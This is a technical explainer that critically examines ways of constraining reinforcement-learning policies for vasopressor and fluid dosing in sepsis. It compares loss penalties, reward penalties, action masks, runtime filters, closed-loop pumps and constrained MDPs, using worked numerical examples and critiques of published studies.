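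The last row suggests how much gradual dosing reduced the policy's estimated benefit. To estimate these values, Jia fitted a Markov decision process to the records and used it to predict the next state and reward wherever a policy departed from the clinicians' decisions. The original policy scored 3.74 points higher than the clinicians and the modified one scored 0.91 higher, so about three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared. Some loss was likely because the reward gives no credit for smooth dosing. The York team reported no margin of error for these estimates, which are doubtful for other reasons too.

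Under both policies, mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's recommendations, which is the check Komorowski and colleagues had used for the AI Clinician. The two policies differ widely in how often they recommend vasopressors, but since both passed, the check cannot show which is better.

### The loss function

To the squared prediction error that a double deep Q-network minimises, Raghu and colleagues had added a penalty on extreme Q-values. Jia and colleagues added another on jumps:

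L(θ) = E[(target − Q(s, a; θ))²] + λ₁ max(|Q(s, a; θ)| − 20, 0) + λ₂ max(|V_change| − 0.75, 0)

E is the average over the training records. The λ₁ term is zero while a Q-value lies between −20 and 20, a range somewhat wider than the final rewards of ±15. The λ₂ term is zero for dose changes up to 0.75 and grows with any excess. V_change is the dose with the highest Q-value minus the dose in the previous step. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily each penalty counts, and the York papers do not give their values.

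The invented patient in the worked example of Q-learning is on no vasopressor at noon, and the network gives its highest value to a dose of 0.786. This change exceeds the threshold by 0.036, so the penalty is 0.036 × λ₂. The prediction error in that example was 0.71, which squares to 0.50. The penalty would equal the square of this one ordinary error if λ₂ were about 14.

With five dose levels, the only possible excess over the 0.75 threshold is 0.036. A move from 0.04 to 0.786 changes the dose by 0.746, so a policy could avoid the penalty by recommending 0.04 for four hours and then the top dose. That change would not be counted as a jump either, because Jia and colleagues used the same threshold for training and for counting jumps. They describe the modified policy's recommendations as much smoother overall, and their chart of each patient's largest change supports this. But they give counts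 only for changes above 0.75, and the other 1,990 patients may include many with a change of 0.746.

A lower threshold would help, but the dose levels limit how far it can usefully be lowered. The step from level 3 to level 4 is 0.516, so any threshold below that would penalise every move into or out of the top level. With a threshold of 0.6, patients could reach the top level without a penalty only from level 3, which is closer to what a clinician would mean by gradual.

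### A penalty without a gradient

A more basic problem with the formula is that the gradient of V_change is almost always zero. Gradient descent trains a neural network by calculating how the loss would change if each parameter moved very slightly, then moving the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. V_change depends on the parameters only through which dose has the highest Q-value, and a very slight movement almost never changes which dose that is.

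At noon the 0.786 dose has a value of 9.6 and the next-best dose, 0.135, has 9.4. If training lowers the 9.6 to 9.5, 0.786 still ranks first and the penalty is still 0.036 × λ₂. The penalty drops to zero only when the two values cross. Everywhere else it is constant, so its gradient is zero. If the formula were programmed exactly as printed, the λ₂ term would therefore have no effect on training, however large the weight.

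The York team may have programmed something different from the formula. They describe the term as penalising the output Q-values when the recommended dose is too far from the previous one, which the formula does not do. A program could do this by multiplying the excess by the Q-value of the preferred dose, so that training lowers that value directly.

Another common fix is to replace the single preferred dose with probabilities. A softmax function turns the Q-values into probabilities that favour the higher ones, and the penalty becomes the average excess across all doses, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose the function first divides each Q-value by 0.2, a setting that controls how strongly it favours the highest. Over the five doses in the example, the dose of 0.786 has a probability of 64% and the average excess is 0.023. If that dose's Q-value falls from 9.6 to 9.4, its probability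 drops to 40% and the average excess to 0.014. The penalty shrinks gradually as the Q-value falls, which gives training a gradient to follow.

The papers do not make clear which method produced the published result, so anyone reproducing it would need the team's code as well as the formula.

### Which dose counts as the previous one

The training records contain only the doses that clinicians gave, so the previous dose in the penalty is most naturally read as the clinician's. The count of jumps seems instead to compare the policy's consecutive recommendations, because Jia and colleagues describe the largest change as a recommendation that goes from level 0 to level 4 in the following step. The two comparisons can disagree, as two invented patients show.

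| | Clinician's dose, 08:00 | Policy's dose, 08:00 | Policy's dose, 12:00 | Change from policy's last dose | Change from dose received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.27 | 0 | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.516 |
| Patient B | 0 | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0 | 0.786 |

Patient B is in more danger at noon. The policy's recommendation has not changed, but the doctor did not follow the first one, so following it now would take the patient from no drug to the top level. Counting jumps between the policy's successive recommendations misses this one but includes one for patient A. The 8% could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often doctors would see such jumps at the bedside.

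The added input is similarly vague. The York papers describe it as the relative dose change compared with the previous vasopressor dose. If the change includes the dose given in the window the policy is choosing for, the input contains the clinician's own decision, which would not yet be available to a system in use. If it refers to an earlier change, it omits the dose level. Going from no drug to 0.135 and going from 0.135 to 0.27 would both appear as 0.135, and a patient on a steady dose would appear as zero whether that dose was zero or 0.786.

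The network therefore also needs the dose as an input. Jia and colleagues list the vasopressors a patient has received among the inputs, but Carey and colleagues, who describe their model as the same one, write that the clinicians' doses are not included. This matters because the penalty depends on the previous dose. A network that cannot infer that dose could respond to the penalty only by lowering its rating of the 0.786 dose for every patient with similar readings, including those already on 0.27.

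### Which of the two changes worked

Jia and colleagues added the new input and the penalty at the same time and reported no ablation, a test in which researchers remove one component at a time to see what it contributed. Four versions would be enough: neither change, the input alone, the penalty alone, and both. If the penalty had no gradient, any change in the results must have come from the new input or from chance variation when the team retrained the network.

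Chance may have contributed a fair amount. Carey and colleagues trained ten networks in the same framework and ranked the patient measurements by their influence on each one. The rankings varied so much between runs that Carey and colleagues advise against using them to evaluate the model. They did not measure large jumps, so their results do not show whether the jump rate is equally unstable. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare*, which tests a closely related type of network, cautions against readily trusting a policy that a small, seemingly unimportant choice can change greatly. The York papers report only one result for each version, so they do not show how far from 8% the rate might be for another network.

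Even so, the fall from 756 patients to 170 is large, and at least some of it probably came from the redesign, although it remains unproven that the penalty caused it.

### Whether 8% is close to clinician practice

Jia and colleagues judged that the policy's rate of 8% met their requirement to stay close to clinician practice, although it is three times the clinicians' rate. With 2,160 patients, the 95% intervals are about 6.7% to 9.0% for the policy and 2.0% to 3.3% for the clinicians, so sampling error does not explain the difference.

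Retraining removed most of the policy's excess of large dose jumps over the clinicians. The original policy recommended large jumps in 699 more patients than the clinicians did, and the modified policy in 113 more. In a hospital that treats 1,000 such patients a year, the modified policy would still recommend at least one large jump in about 79 of them, compared with 26 under the clinicians' dosing. Doctors would have to notice and reject the unjustified ones.

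The comparison also doesn't show which patients had the large dose changes. Some of the 57 may have collapsed suddenly and needed a large increase. If the policy made large changes in those same patients and in some others, a reviewer could examine the others one by one. If it made them in entirely different patients, even a rate equal to the clinicians' would not be reassuring. The York papers do not report this overlap, and a requirement that the policy stay close to clinicians' practice should include it.

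### The AI Clinician and four unsafe scenarios

Jia later examined Komorowski and colleagues' AI Clinician. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), she identified its lack of hard-coded rules to prevent obviously dangerous decisions as a hazard. To address this, Festor, Jia and colleagues, a team from Imperial College London and York, defined four such decisions in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), all extreme cases of too much or too little fluid or vasopressor.

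All four combine a patient's condition with a treatment that is dangerous in that condition. None is about a change between doses. Two use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. All pressures are in mmHg, and MAP is mean arterial pressure.

| Scenario | Condition | Unsafe treatment | Decisions with this condition | Clinicians chose the unsafe treatment |
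|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | no vasopressor, and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | vasopressor above 0.65 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP 55 or lower, CVP 5 or lower | no fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
| D | MAP 75 or higher, CVP 15 or higher, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | more than 240 ml of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

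In scenarios A and C, clinicians took the supposedly unsafe course more often than not. Intensive-care staff are unlikely to neglect half of their patients with very low blood pressure, so the definitions probably catch many deliberate decisions. In support of this, Festor and colleagues found that the untreated patients in scenario A tended to have low SOFA scores and low lactate, so clinicians may have tolerated a low pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. They add that the data still include some patients at the end of life, and mention patients with bleeding around the brain, in whom doctors may raise blood pressure on purpose.

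The original AI Clinician already chose the unsafe treatment less often than clinicians did in scenarios A, B and D, but the difference in scenario C was not statistically significant. The team repeated the comparison over a range of blood-pressure thresholds because there is no agreed cut-off for low or high pressure. The significance test treats each decision as independent, although many come from the same patient, so the differences are less certain than the test results suggest.

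### Retraining with a penalty in the reward

The AI Clinician's reward originally depended only on survival to 90 days. Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points each time a recorded decision matched one of the four scenarios, then retrained the system with Q-learning. They found by trial and error that 30 points was necessary and sufficient to change the policy.

| | Unsafe decisions, out of 984,269 | Estimated value (median) |
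|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 0 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 99.5 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 90 |

Festor and colleagues report a 12% reduction relative to clinicians. About half of that reduction was there before they added any penalty. Between the original and the retrained system, unsafe decisions fell by 1,150, or 5.7%, and this smaller figure is the one that measures the penalty. (The total for clinicians is itself uncertain. The counts for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the published total. Decisions that match two scenarios could explain the gap, but so could a mistyped digit.)

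The effect is small for a penalty of 30 points, and how the system represents patients may be one reason. The original AI Clinician recommends one treatment for each of its roughly 750 states. If the retrained version still did this, patients with a pressure of 53 could share a state with others at 60, and the policy could not treat them differently. If one patient in ten in a state had a pressure below 55, the average penalty for leaving the whole state untreated would be 3 points per decision instead of 30, which may be too little to change the recommendation.

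The retrained policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often. Festor and colleagues think this may be a correction for untreated low blood pressure, the hazard in scenarios A and C. A clinician would hope for this kind of change, but the researchers did not assess what happened to patients after safe and unsafe decisions.

The fall in value from 99.5 to 90 is difficult to interpret because only the second figure includes the penalties. Some decline would appear even if the retrained policy saved just as many lives. Festor and colleagues acknowledge this, but still conclude that the usual trade-off between safety and performance is hardly visible. The 9.5-point difference is about a third of one penalty, and could come from occasional penalties, lower survival or both. Reporting survival and unsafe decisions separately would have shown which.

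### Loss penalties and reward penalties compared

If the penalty for large dose changes is part of the reward, clinicians can discuss whether its weight is too high or too low. In the York model, the rewards for survival and death differ by 30 points. With a 3-point penalty, a large jump in dose would therefore be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of survival by more than ten percentage points, ignoring discounting and the small rewards for SOFA and lactate. The weight λ₂ in the York loss, by contrast, converts an excess dose into units of squared prediction error and has no clinical meaning.

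A reward penalty also affects earlier decisions in the stay, because Q-learning counts later rewards when it values an action. A policy can learn to start a low dose at 08:00 to avoid the penalty for a large increase at noon. The state must include the previous dose because the reward depends on it. The York penalty applies to each recommendation separately and does not directly encourage the policy to prepare for the next one.

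An advantage of the loss penalty is that it applies to the dose the policy currently prefers, even if no clinician ever gave that dose to a similar patient. Festor and colleagues' penalty applies to clinicians' decisions, so the program can learn that a treatment is unsafe only from records of its use, and Scenario C supplies just 356 examples. The loss penalty also leaves the reward unchanged, so the York values of 10.9 and 8.07 are on the same scale.

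Neither penalty guarantees that a policy will keep to the limit, because the policy still takes the action with the highest estimated value. At noon, the invented patient's 0.786 dose has an estimated value 0.2 higher than that of the 0.135 dose, so subtracting 0.3 for the jump would rank it below the 0.135 dose. In another patient the difference might be 2, and the same penalty would not change which dose ranks higher. A working version of the loss penalty has the same weakness, since training leaves some excess dose wherever removing it would increase the prediction error more than it would reduce the penalty.

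A penalty so large that no benefit could outweigh it would be hard for a network to learn and would conflict with the existing λ₁ term. With exact Q-values, a penalty of about 35 points would be enough to rule out large jumps in the York model whenever another dose was available. But a network only estimates Q-values, and clinicians made large jumps in fewer than 3% of patients, so it has few examples from which to learn the penalty. With the penalty, a jump followed by death would have a value near −50, while the λ₁ term pushes every Q-value back towards the range from −20 to 20.

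A heavy penalty on every change of dose could also lead the policy to leave patients on whatever they were already receiving, including those who were receiving nothing. Festor and colleagues suggest tuning the penalty for each scenario until the balance between safety and performance is satisfactory. A designer who does this should use validation data to choose the penalty's weight, then measure violations on patients whose data the program has not used before. The measured violation rate could still change at another hospital.

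*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* uses another kind of loss penalty, one that doesn't require a list of hazards. Its method, conservative Q-learning, deliberately underestimates the value of treatments that are rare in the records. Clinicians seldom make large dose changes, so the method should discourage such changes, provided the state includes the previous dose. It would do little about scenario A, where clinicians withheld treatment in more than half of the cases. It could also discourage a treatment that is rare because few patients need it, such as a very high dose in extreme shock.

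## Restricting which doses the policy can choose

A penalty on large dose changes leaves every dose available, so the policy can still choose a large change if its estimated value is high enough to outweigh the penalty. To rule out large changes, a designer can leave them out of the list of actions, exclude them when the policy picks an action, or add a separate program that checks each recommendation before anyone acts on it.

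### Recommending a change instead of a dose

Most sepsis models choose a dose, but a policy can instead choose a change to the current dose, such as raising or lowering it by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute or holding it steady. If the list of actions contains no large change, the policy cannot recommend one. This design also settles which dose counts as the previous one, because each change is relative to what the patient is receiving now.

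Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing with End-to-end Recurrent Q-learning for Dual Vasopressor Control*, tested this idea on patients with septic shock. Their records came from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, and eICU, a database covering many hospitals. The policy controlled two drugs. It could only switch vasopressin on or off, because clinicians give it at a single dose. For norepinephrine, the team compared three kinds of action:

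- continuous: any dose from 0 to 0.5
- discrete: one of 3, 5 or 10 evenly spaced doses in the same range
- directional: a change from the current dose in steps of 0.05, up to a maximum of either 0.1 or 0.2 per decision.

Under the directional design, raising norepinephrine from 0 to 0.5 takes at least five decisions if each change is limited to 0.1, and at least three if the limit is 0.2. The state includes the current dose, and the program removes any change that would take the dose out of range.

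The team trained the policies with conservative Q-learning, in which a setting called α controls how much the method lowers its value estimates for rare treatments. The reward was +10 for survival and −10 for death, with a small adjustment at each step that favoured using less vasopressor. The table shows results for the α that performed best on validation data.

| Norepinephrine actions | Average gain in Q-value over clinicians' actions | "Survival improvement probability" | Decisions with vasopressin on |
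|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0 | – | 38.8% |
| Continuous | 0.185 | 6.3% | 77.8% |
| 10 discrete doses | 0.309 | 6.4% | 92.3% |
| Directional, up to 0.1 | 0.136 | not reported | 12.4% |
| Directional, up to 0.2 | 0.511 | 25.1% | 97.3% |

Zou and colleagues calculated the 25.1% by taking the proportion of the policy's Q-values that exceeded the clinicians' average Q-value and subtracting 50 percentage points, so it does not measure an increase in survival. The same network scored the policy and the clinicians, and the policy picks whichever action that network rates highest, so it was almost certain to score at least as well as the clinicians.

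The scores are also hard to compare between rows. The average Q-value of the clinicians' actions ranged from 0.42 to 4.36 depending on the network used to score them, even though the actions were the same each time. Some variation is expected, because a Q-value is calculated as if the learned policy chose every action after the current one. But the range is tenfold, so a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 between designs doesn't mean much.

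The best result also depends heavily on α. With the 0.2 maximum, raising α from 0 to 0.0001 cut the gain from 0.511 to 0.143 and vasopressin use from 97.3% to 31.3% of decisions. The tighter 0.1 maximum did worse than continuous dosing on the team's own measure. The study therefore shows that directional dosing can be built, but gives little reason to think it saves more patients.

The 0.5 ceiling may restrict treatment more than the step size does. It rules out a large jump, as the York team defined it, even for the continuous policy. It also rules out the doses that clinicians gave the sickest patients in the York data, where the top level had a median of 0.786. Limiting one drug does not keep a policy from overusing another. Vasopressin had no comparable restriction, and three of the four policies in the table used it at least twice as often as clinicians did.

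Directional actions also make some training records hard to use. If a clinician raised the dose by 0.3 but the largest increase on the action list is 0.1, the record has no matching action. Recording the change as 0.1 would attribute the effect of a large increase to a small one. Dropping such records would remove some of the patients who deteriorated fastest.

### Masking doses outside the limit

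An action mask avoids this problem by keeping doses as the actions. The program first removes every dose that is too far from the previous one, and the policy then chooses the remaining dose with the highest Q-value. A large dose change in the recorded data can still be used for training, even though the policy is not allowed to repeat it.

Take an invented patient who is on no vasopressor at 08:00. The policy can wait or start the drug at 0.27. The York limit of 0.75 applies, and these are the Q-values at noon after each choice:

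| Dose at noon | 0 | 0.04 | 0.135 | 0.27 | 0.786 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After waiting (previous dose 0) | 6.0 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 12.0 |
| After starting (previous dose 0.27) | 6.2 | 7.3 | 9.1 | 10.0 | 9.4 |

If the policy waits, a dose of 0.786 at noon would break the limit, so the mask removes that dose and the policy chooses 0.135, with a value of 7.5. If the policy starts the drug at 08:00, all five doses are within the limit and the policy stays at 0.27, with a value of 10.0, so starting early is clearly better.

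However, a policy will not learn this if the mask applies only when the policy chooses a dose. Ordinary Q-learning computes the target for the 08:00 decision from the highest value at noon, whether or not the mask permits that dose. With no reward in between and γ = 0.99, the target is 0.99 × 12.0 = 11.88 for waiting and 0.99 × 10.0 = 9.90 for starting. The policy therefore waits, but at noon the mask blocks the jump worth 12.0, and the patient is left with an option worth 7.5.

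The remedy is to use the same mask in the training target:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), taken only over doses a′ within the limit in state s′

The target for waiting falls to 0.99 × 7.5 = 7.43 and the target for starting stays at 9.90, so the policy starts the drug at 08:00. In a double deep Q-network, the online network would select the next dose from only the permitted doses, and the target network would estimate that dose's value.

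*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) introduced this change to the target and gave an example with the same structure. Unconstrained Q-learning takes an unsafe path with a return of 3. Masking only when choosing an action leads to a safe path with a return of 1, because the program has already passed the point where a better safe path branches off. Masking in the target as well finds the best safe path, which has a return of 2.

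They also compared masking with a penalty in small artificial problems where the reward for reaching an unsafe state was negative infinity. Q-learning with the mask needed 25% fewer samples to find the best safe policy when there was one misleading path, and up to 90% fewer when there were ten. In a larger test on lane changes by self-driving cars, it outperformed reward penalties, loss penalties, and masking applied only when choosing an action. None of these tests involved patients, but the argument about the target applies to any problem where early decisions affect which later ones are permitted.

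The masked target can be computed from sepsis records because each training step includes the dose the clinician gave, which is the previous dose for the next state. As with the penalties, the network must also take that dose as an input.

Another kind of mask permits only treatments seen often enough in similar patients. In *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, Chun (2026) compared one method that uses such a mask, batch-constrained Q-learning, with conservative Q-learning and plain imitation of clinicians on 54,551 intensive-care stays. Despite this restriction, the batch-constrained policy departed from clinicians' dosing more than the other two did. Like conservative Q-learning, this kind of mask does little to prevent harmful choices that clinicians make often.

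### Checking recommendations at run time

A runtime filter operates outside the learned policy and blocks or replaces any recommendation that breaks a limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such a module a "shield" and treats an action mask as one form of it. A mask inside the policy works on the Q-values of all the doses, while a separate filter may need only the recommended dose, the patient's current dose and the rule. Engineers can test such a filter without understanding the neural network, and keep it when they retrain the policy.

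They also have to decide what replaces a blocked dose, because filters that obey the same limit can give different treatments. For the invented patient who waited, the policy recommends 0.786 at noon. A filter that substitutes the nearest permitted dose gives 0.27, while one with access to the Q-values gives the best permitted dose, 0.135. A filter that holds the current dose gives nothing.

Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained a policy under constraints and then added a filter that checked each action against clinical guidelines before execution. Their training method, CPQ-IQL, combines two offline methods, constraint-penalised Q-learning and implicit Q-learning, and penalises constraint violations. They tested the system in Choudhary and colleagues' simulated intensive-care unit with five random seeds.

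Zhang and Mi derived four constraints from the 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines. Such guidelines mostly match treatments to conditions, so the constraints probably resemble Festor and colleagues' scenarios more than a limit on dose changes. The study is therefore better evidence about filters in general than about gradual dosing.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Violation rate of the learned policy | 22.88% |
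| Violation rate with the filter | 0.41% |
| Decisions the filter altered | about 21% |
| Simulated survival of the learned policy | 78.4% |

The violation rates appear to be shares of decisions, since the drop of 22.5 percentage points is close to the share of decisions the filter altered. (Zhang and Mi call this a reduction of 97.2%, but the two rates give 98.2%.)

The filter was almost entirely responsible for enforcing the rules. CPQ-IQL had the lowest violation rate of the learning methods in the comparison, but it still broke a rule in more than a fifth of its decisions. The filter would alter almost four of the 18 decisions in a full 72-hour record on average, so the learned policy's results without the filter are a poor guide to what patients would receive. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), a theoretical paper on filters, makes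 the general point that performance should be measured for the policy and filter together.

The 78.4% survival rate is another reason to doubt the policy. Unless Zhang and Mi changed the simulator, random actions achieve about the same rate. The filter could raise survival if the guidelines are better than the policy, or lower it if its replacement doses disrupt a sequence of treatments that made sense as a whole.

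Frequent overrides also suggest that training and use don't match. A filter added after training works like a mask applied only when an action is chosen, so the policy may still pick treatments that prepare for later ones it cannot give. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends learning from the executed action instead of the proposed one. In old records, every executed action was a clinician's, so the nearest equivalent is to build the filter's rule into the training target. *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Seurin, Preux and Pietquin, 2019) notes that a program cannot learn from its mistakes if its forbidden actions are simply rejected. It adds a term to the loss that teaches the program which actions are forbidden. In its experiments, the program then chose forbidden actions less often during learning.

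A filter that checks every rule and always has a permitted action to fall back on should leave no violations. The remaining 0.41% could come from states where the four constraints conflict, so that any treatment breaks one of them. They could also come from a rule about the patient's later condition, which a check on the dose cannot guarantee. These violations need an explanation because even a low rate adds up over many decisions. If they occurred independently, a rate of 0.41% per decision would mean at least one violation in about 7% of patients with 18 decisions.

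Researchers can look for such states before a policy is in use. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) examines policies in the same simulator with a model checker, a program that calculates exact probabilities over all the states a policy can reach. One of these policies, trained for safety, achieves the best survival rate possible in the simulator, so a safe policy need not have a rate as low as 78.4%. The guarantees hold only for the simulator, which was built from about 17,000 patient records.

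### Pumps that adjust norepinephrine automatically

Closed-loop controllers, which measure blood pressure and change the pump rate themselves, already operate under limits of this kind. In the randomised trial *Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control*, a computer recalculated the infusion rate every seven minutes, aiming for a mean arterial pressure of 65 to 75 mmHg. It applied fuzzy logic, a set of graded if-then rules, to the pressure and its recent change. The system could raise or lower the rate by up to 20% without human oversight, and a separate rule covered larger changes.

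Because the controller acts often, a limit of 20% still allows a fast response. Eight consecutive 20% increases take 56 minutes and raise the dose from 0.1 to 0.43. A sepsis policy that decided every four hours under the same limit would reach only 0.12 at its first decision.

According to the review *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure*, fuzzy-logic control shortened weaning in septic shock and used much less norepinephrine. However, the meta-analysis *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* found no significant difference in total norepinephrine dose between closed-loop and manual control across six randomised trials. Only three trials reported major adverse events. The pooled risk ratio for closed-loop versus manual control was 0.73, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 3.44, which is compatible with a large benefit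 or serious harm.

These controllers also have an easier task than a sepsis policy because they aim for a target blood pressure and can measure the result within minutes. In *Systolic Arterial Pressure Control Using an Automated Closed-Loop System for Vasopressor Infusion*, a study of 12 surgical patients, such a system kept systolic pressure within 10% of its target 92.4% of the time. A policy trained on survival gets no such quick feedback. Evidence that limits work in these pumps therefore supports setting an outer limit on doses, but it is little help in judging how well a sepsis policy chooses doses within that limit.

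### Rescue doses and differences between patients

The main objection to a fixed limit is that patients respond very differently to the same drug. The review of closed-loop systems describes a simulation in which a vasopressor controller remained effective for patients with a tenth to ten times the expected response. If a typical patient needs a dose increase of 0.1 to reach the target pressure, a patient with a tenth of the typical response needs an increase of 1.0. With a limit of 0.1 per decision, the typical patient reaches the target in one decision, but the less responsive patient needs ten, which take 40 hours at four-hour intervals.

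No single number suits both patients. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) argues that exact cost functions are inherently hard to specify in healthcare, so it infers the limits from clinicians' behaviour.

A tight limit on dose increases could also worsen undertreatment of the sickest patients if the policy is already biased against aggressive treatment. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) found this bias in policies learned from records. Healthier patients receive less treatment and survive more often, so if a model groups them with sicker patients, giving little treatment looks effective. Even after Liu and colleagues reduced this bias, their policy recommended the highest vasopressor doses less often than clinicians gave them.

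In an advisory system, a clinician can override the limit, provided they know it has taken effect. If a filter silently replaces 0.786 with 0.135, the clinician sees an ordinary recommendation and has no reason to look again. A very large increase recommended by the policy could be a mistake or a sign that the patient is collapsing, and both deserve attention. The display should therefore show the blocked dose and the reason for blocking it.

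Liu, Greenstein and colleagues propose a suitable display, which marks ranges of doses as accepted, rejected or never observed in comparable patients instead of recommending a single dose. It could also mark doses that exceed the limit. But their policy rejected 69.9% of clinicians' actual decisions as worse than its own choice, and doctors would probably start to ignore warnings that frequent. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns of such alert fatigue and recommends that evaluations record how clinicians override the system and how long they take to respond. When clinicians can accept, change or ignore the system's advice, the treatment patients receive comes from a joint policy of clinician and machine.

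The limit can also vary with the patient's state. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 study of simulated diabetes treatment, uses a filter that combines fixed clinical rules with the patient's predicted glucose. The study tested eight safe reinforcement-learning algorithms and found a gap between how well they kept to the constraints in training and how safe they were with patients whose physiology differed. A similar filter for vasopressors could use the patient's response to the last increase. If an extra 0.05 raised blood pressure by only 1 mmHg, the next permitted step could be larger.

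A filter like this depends on accurate predictions. A faulty pressure reading could make a patient look unresponsive to treatment, and the filter would then permit a larger dose when the limit should be strictest. A fixed limit is cruder, but it needs only the current dose and is much easier to test. For a system that advises a doctor, a fixed limit with a visible warning seems better, since the doctor can still order the rescue dose. A pump that adjusts doses automatically needs either a limit that can widen in an emergency or someone close enough to respond within minutes.

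## Limits on total risk and constraints learned from clinicians

Masks and filters limit each decision separately. A designer can instead limit the total risk over a patient's stay, which lets the policy make an occasional large dose change where the benefit seems greatest. The designer then has to define what counts as risk, and some researchers try to learn this from clinicians' decisions.

### A budget for total risk

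The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. Each decision has a cost as well as a reward, and the policy should earn as much reward as possible while its expected total cost stays within a budget:

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ κ

Here E is the average over patients treated under the policy, cₜ is the cost of decision t, and κ is the budget. To limit large jumps, a designer can set the cost to 1 for every dose change above 0.75 and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the total cost is the number of large jumps in a stay.

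Many algorithms solve this problem with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which works as an adjustable penalty weight. The program looks for the policy with the highest value of reward minus λ times cost, then updates the weight:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (expected cost − κ))

The step size η controls how fast the weight λ changes. While the policy exceeds its budget, λ rises and the penalty for each jump increases. Once the policy is under budget, λ falls, though never below zero.

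Suppose only two policies are available and the budget is 0.1 jumps per patient.

| Invented policy | Expected return | Jumps per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 9 | 0.35 |
| Cautious | 8 | 0.05 |

With λ at 0, the program picks the bold policy, which is 0.25 over budget. If η is 2, λ rises by 0.5 per round and reaches 3.5 after seven rounds. The bold policy then scores 9 − 3.5 × 0.35 = 7.78 and the cautious one 7.83, so the program switches. The cautious policy is 0.05 under budget, so λ falls by 0.1 per round until it reaches 3.3, where the bold policy scores higher again. From then on, training repeats a cycle of one bold round and five cautious ones, which averages exactly 0.1 jumps per patient.

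The best solution here is therefore to give the bold policy to one patient in six, chosen at random. Few clinicians would agree to treat identical patients differently at random to use up a risk budget. A designer who keeps the last policy from training may end up with one that is far over the budget or well under it.

This has an advantage over a fixed penalty because the designer chooses how many jumps to allow, a number clinicians can discuss, and training finds the weight. Festor and colleagues had to find their penalty of 30 points by trial and error. The final weight is also worth reporting because clinicians can compare it with the reward for survival, as they would a fixed penalty. In this example, it settles near 3.3 points per jump.

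When the program learns from old records, it has to estimate the expected cost as well as the expected reward. If the cost estimate is too low, λ falls towards zero and the constraint stops working without any visible sign. The estimate is likely to be poor for large jumps in dose, which are rare in the records.

### What the average hides

A budget of 0.1 jumps per patient allows ten jumps among a hundred patients, even if all ten happen to the same patient.

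| Ten jumps among 100 patients | Jumps per patient | Patients with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| One jump in each of ten patients | 0.1 | 10% |
| Ten jumps in one patient | 0.1 | 1% |

Both policies meet the budget exactly. With the York dose levels, the patient with ten jumps would go from no drug to the top level and back five times within 72 hours. By the York measure, which counts patients with at least one jump, this patient's policy would be ten times safer than the other.

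Discounting also reduces the weight of late jumps. A jump at the last decision of a full 72-hour record counts as 0.84 of a jump with γ = 0.99, and as only 0.17 with γ = 0.9. A late jump is no less dangerous than an early one, so the cost should have a discount factor of 1 even if the reward does not. The total remains finite because stays in the data have a fixed maximum length.

A designer can limit the share of patients who have any jump in dose, or give the sickest patients a separate budget. Because the amounts counted against the budget cannot be negative, an average budget of zero requires every patient's total to be zero, but it also removes the flexibility that a budget is meant to provide.

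### Inferring the cost from clinicians' records

All of these versions require a hand-written cost function. In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang and colleagues instead infer the cost from clinicians' records with their Constraint Transformer. They argue that a hand-written cost function usually ignores how much a particular patient can tolerate, must be rewritten for each new hazard, and relies on correct medical knowledge.

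An illustrative cost function adds 1 if a patient receives more than 2,000 ml of fluid in four hours, and another 1 if the vasopressor dose exceeds 1 microgram per kilogram per minute. It therefore assigns the same value to 3,000 ml of fluid as to 2,001 ml. A policy trained with this function never recommended more than 0.0011 micrograms per kilogram per minute of vasopressor, which is practically none.

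This is weak evidence against written costs. The rule assigns no cost to a dose of 0.5, so it doesn't directly discourage that dose, and the training method may explain the result. Fang and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 write a cost that penalizes large changes in vasopressor dose. That version is the closest to a dose-change limit, but they left it out of their comparison of unsafe doses.

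Their case for using the patient's history is stronger. They show that physicians gave different vasopressor doses to patients whose current readings were the same, presumably because they knew what had happened before. The Constraint Transformer therefore takes in the whole sequence of states and doses. A transformer is a neural network that can draw on other items in a sequence when it processes each one. Here it assigns a cost cₜ to each time step from that step and the earlier ones. An additional layer assigns each step a weight wₜ, and the total cost of the treatment is

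C = w₀c₀ + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

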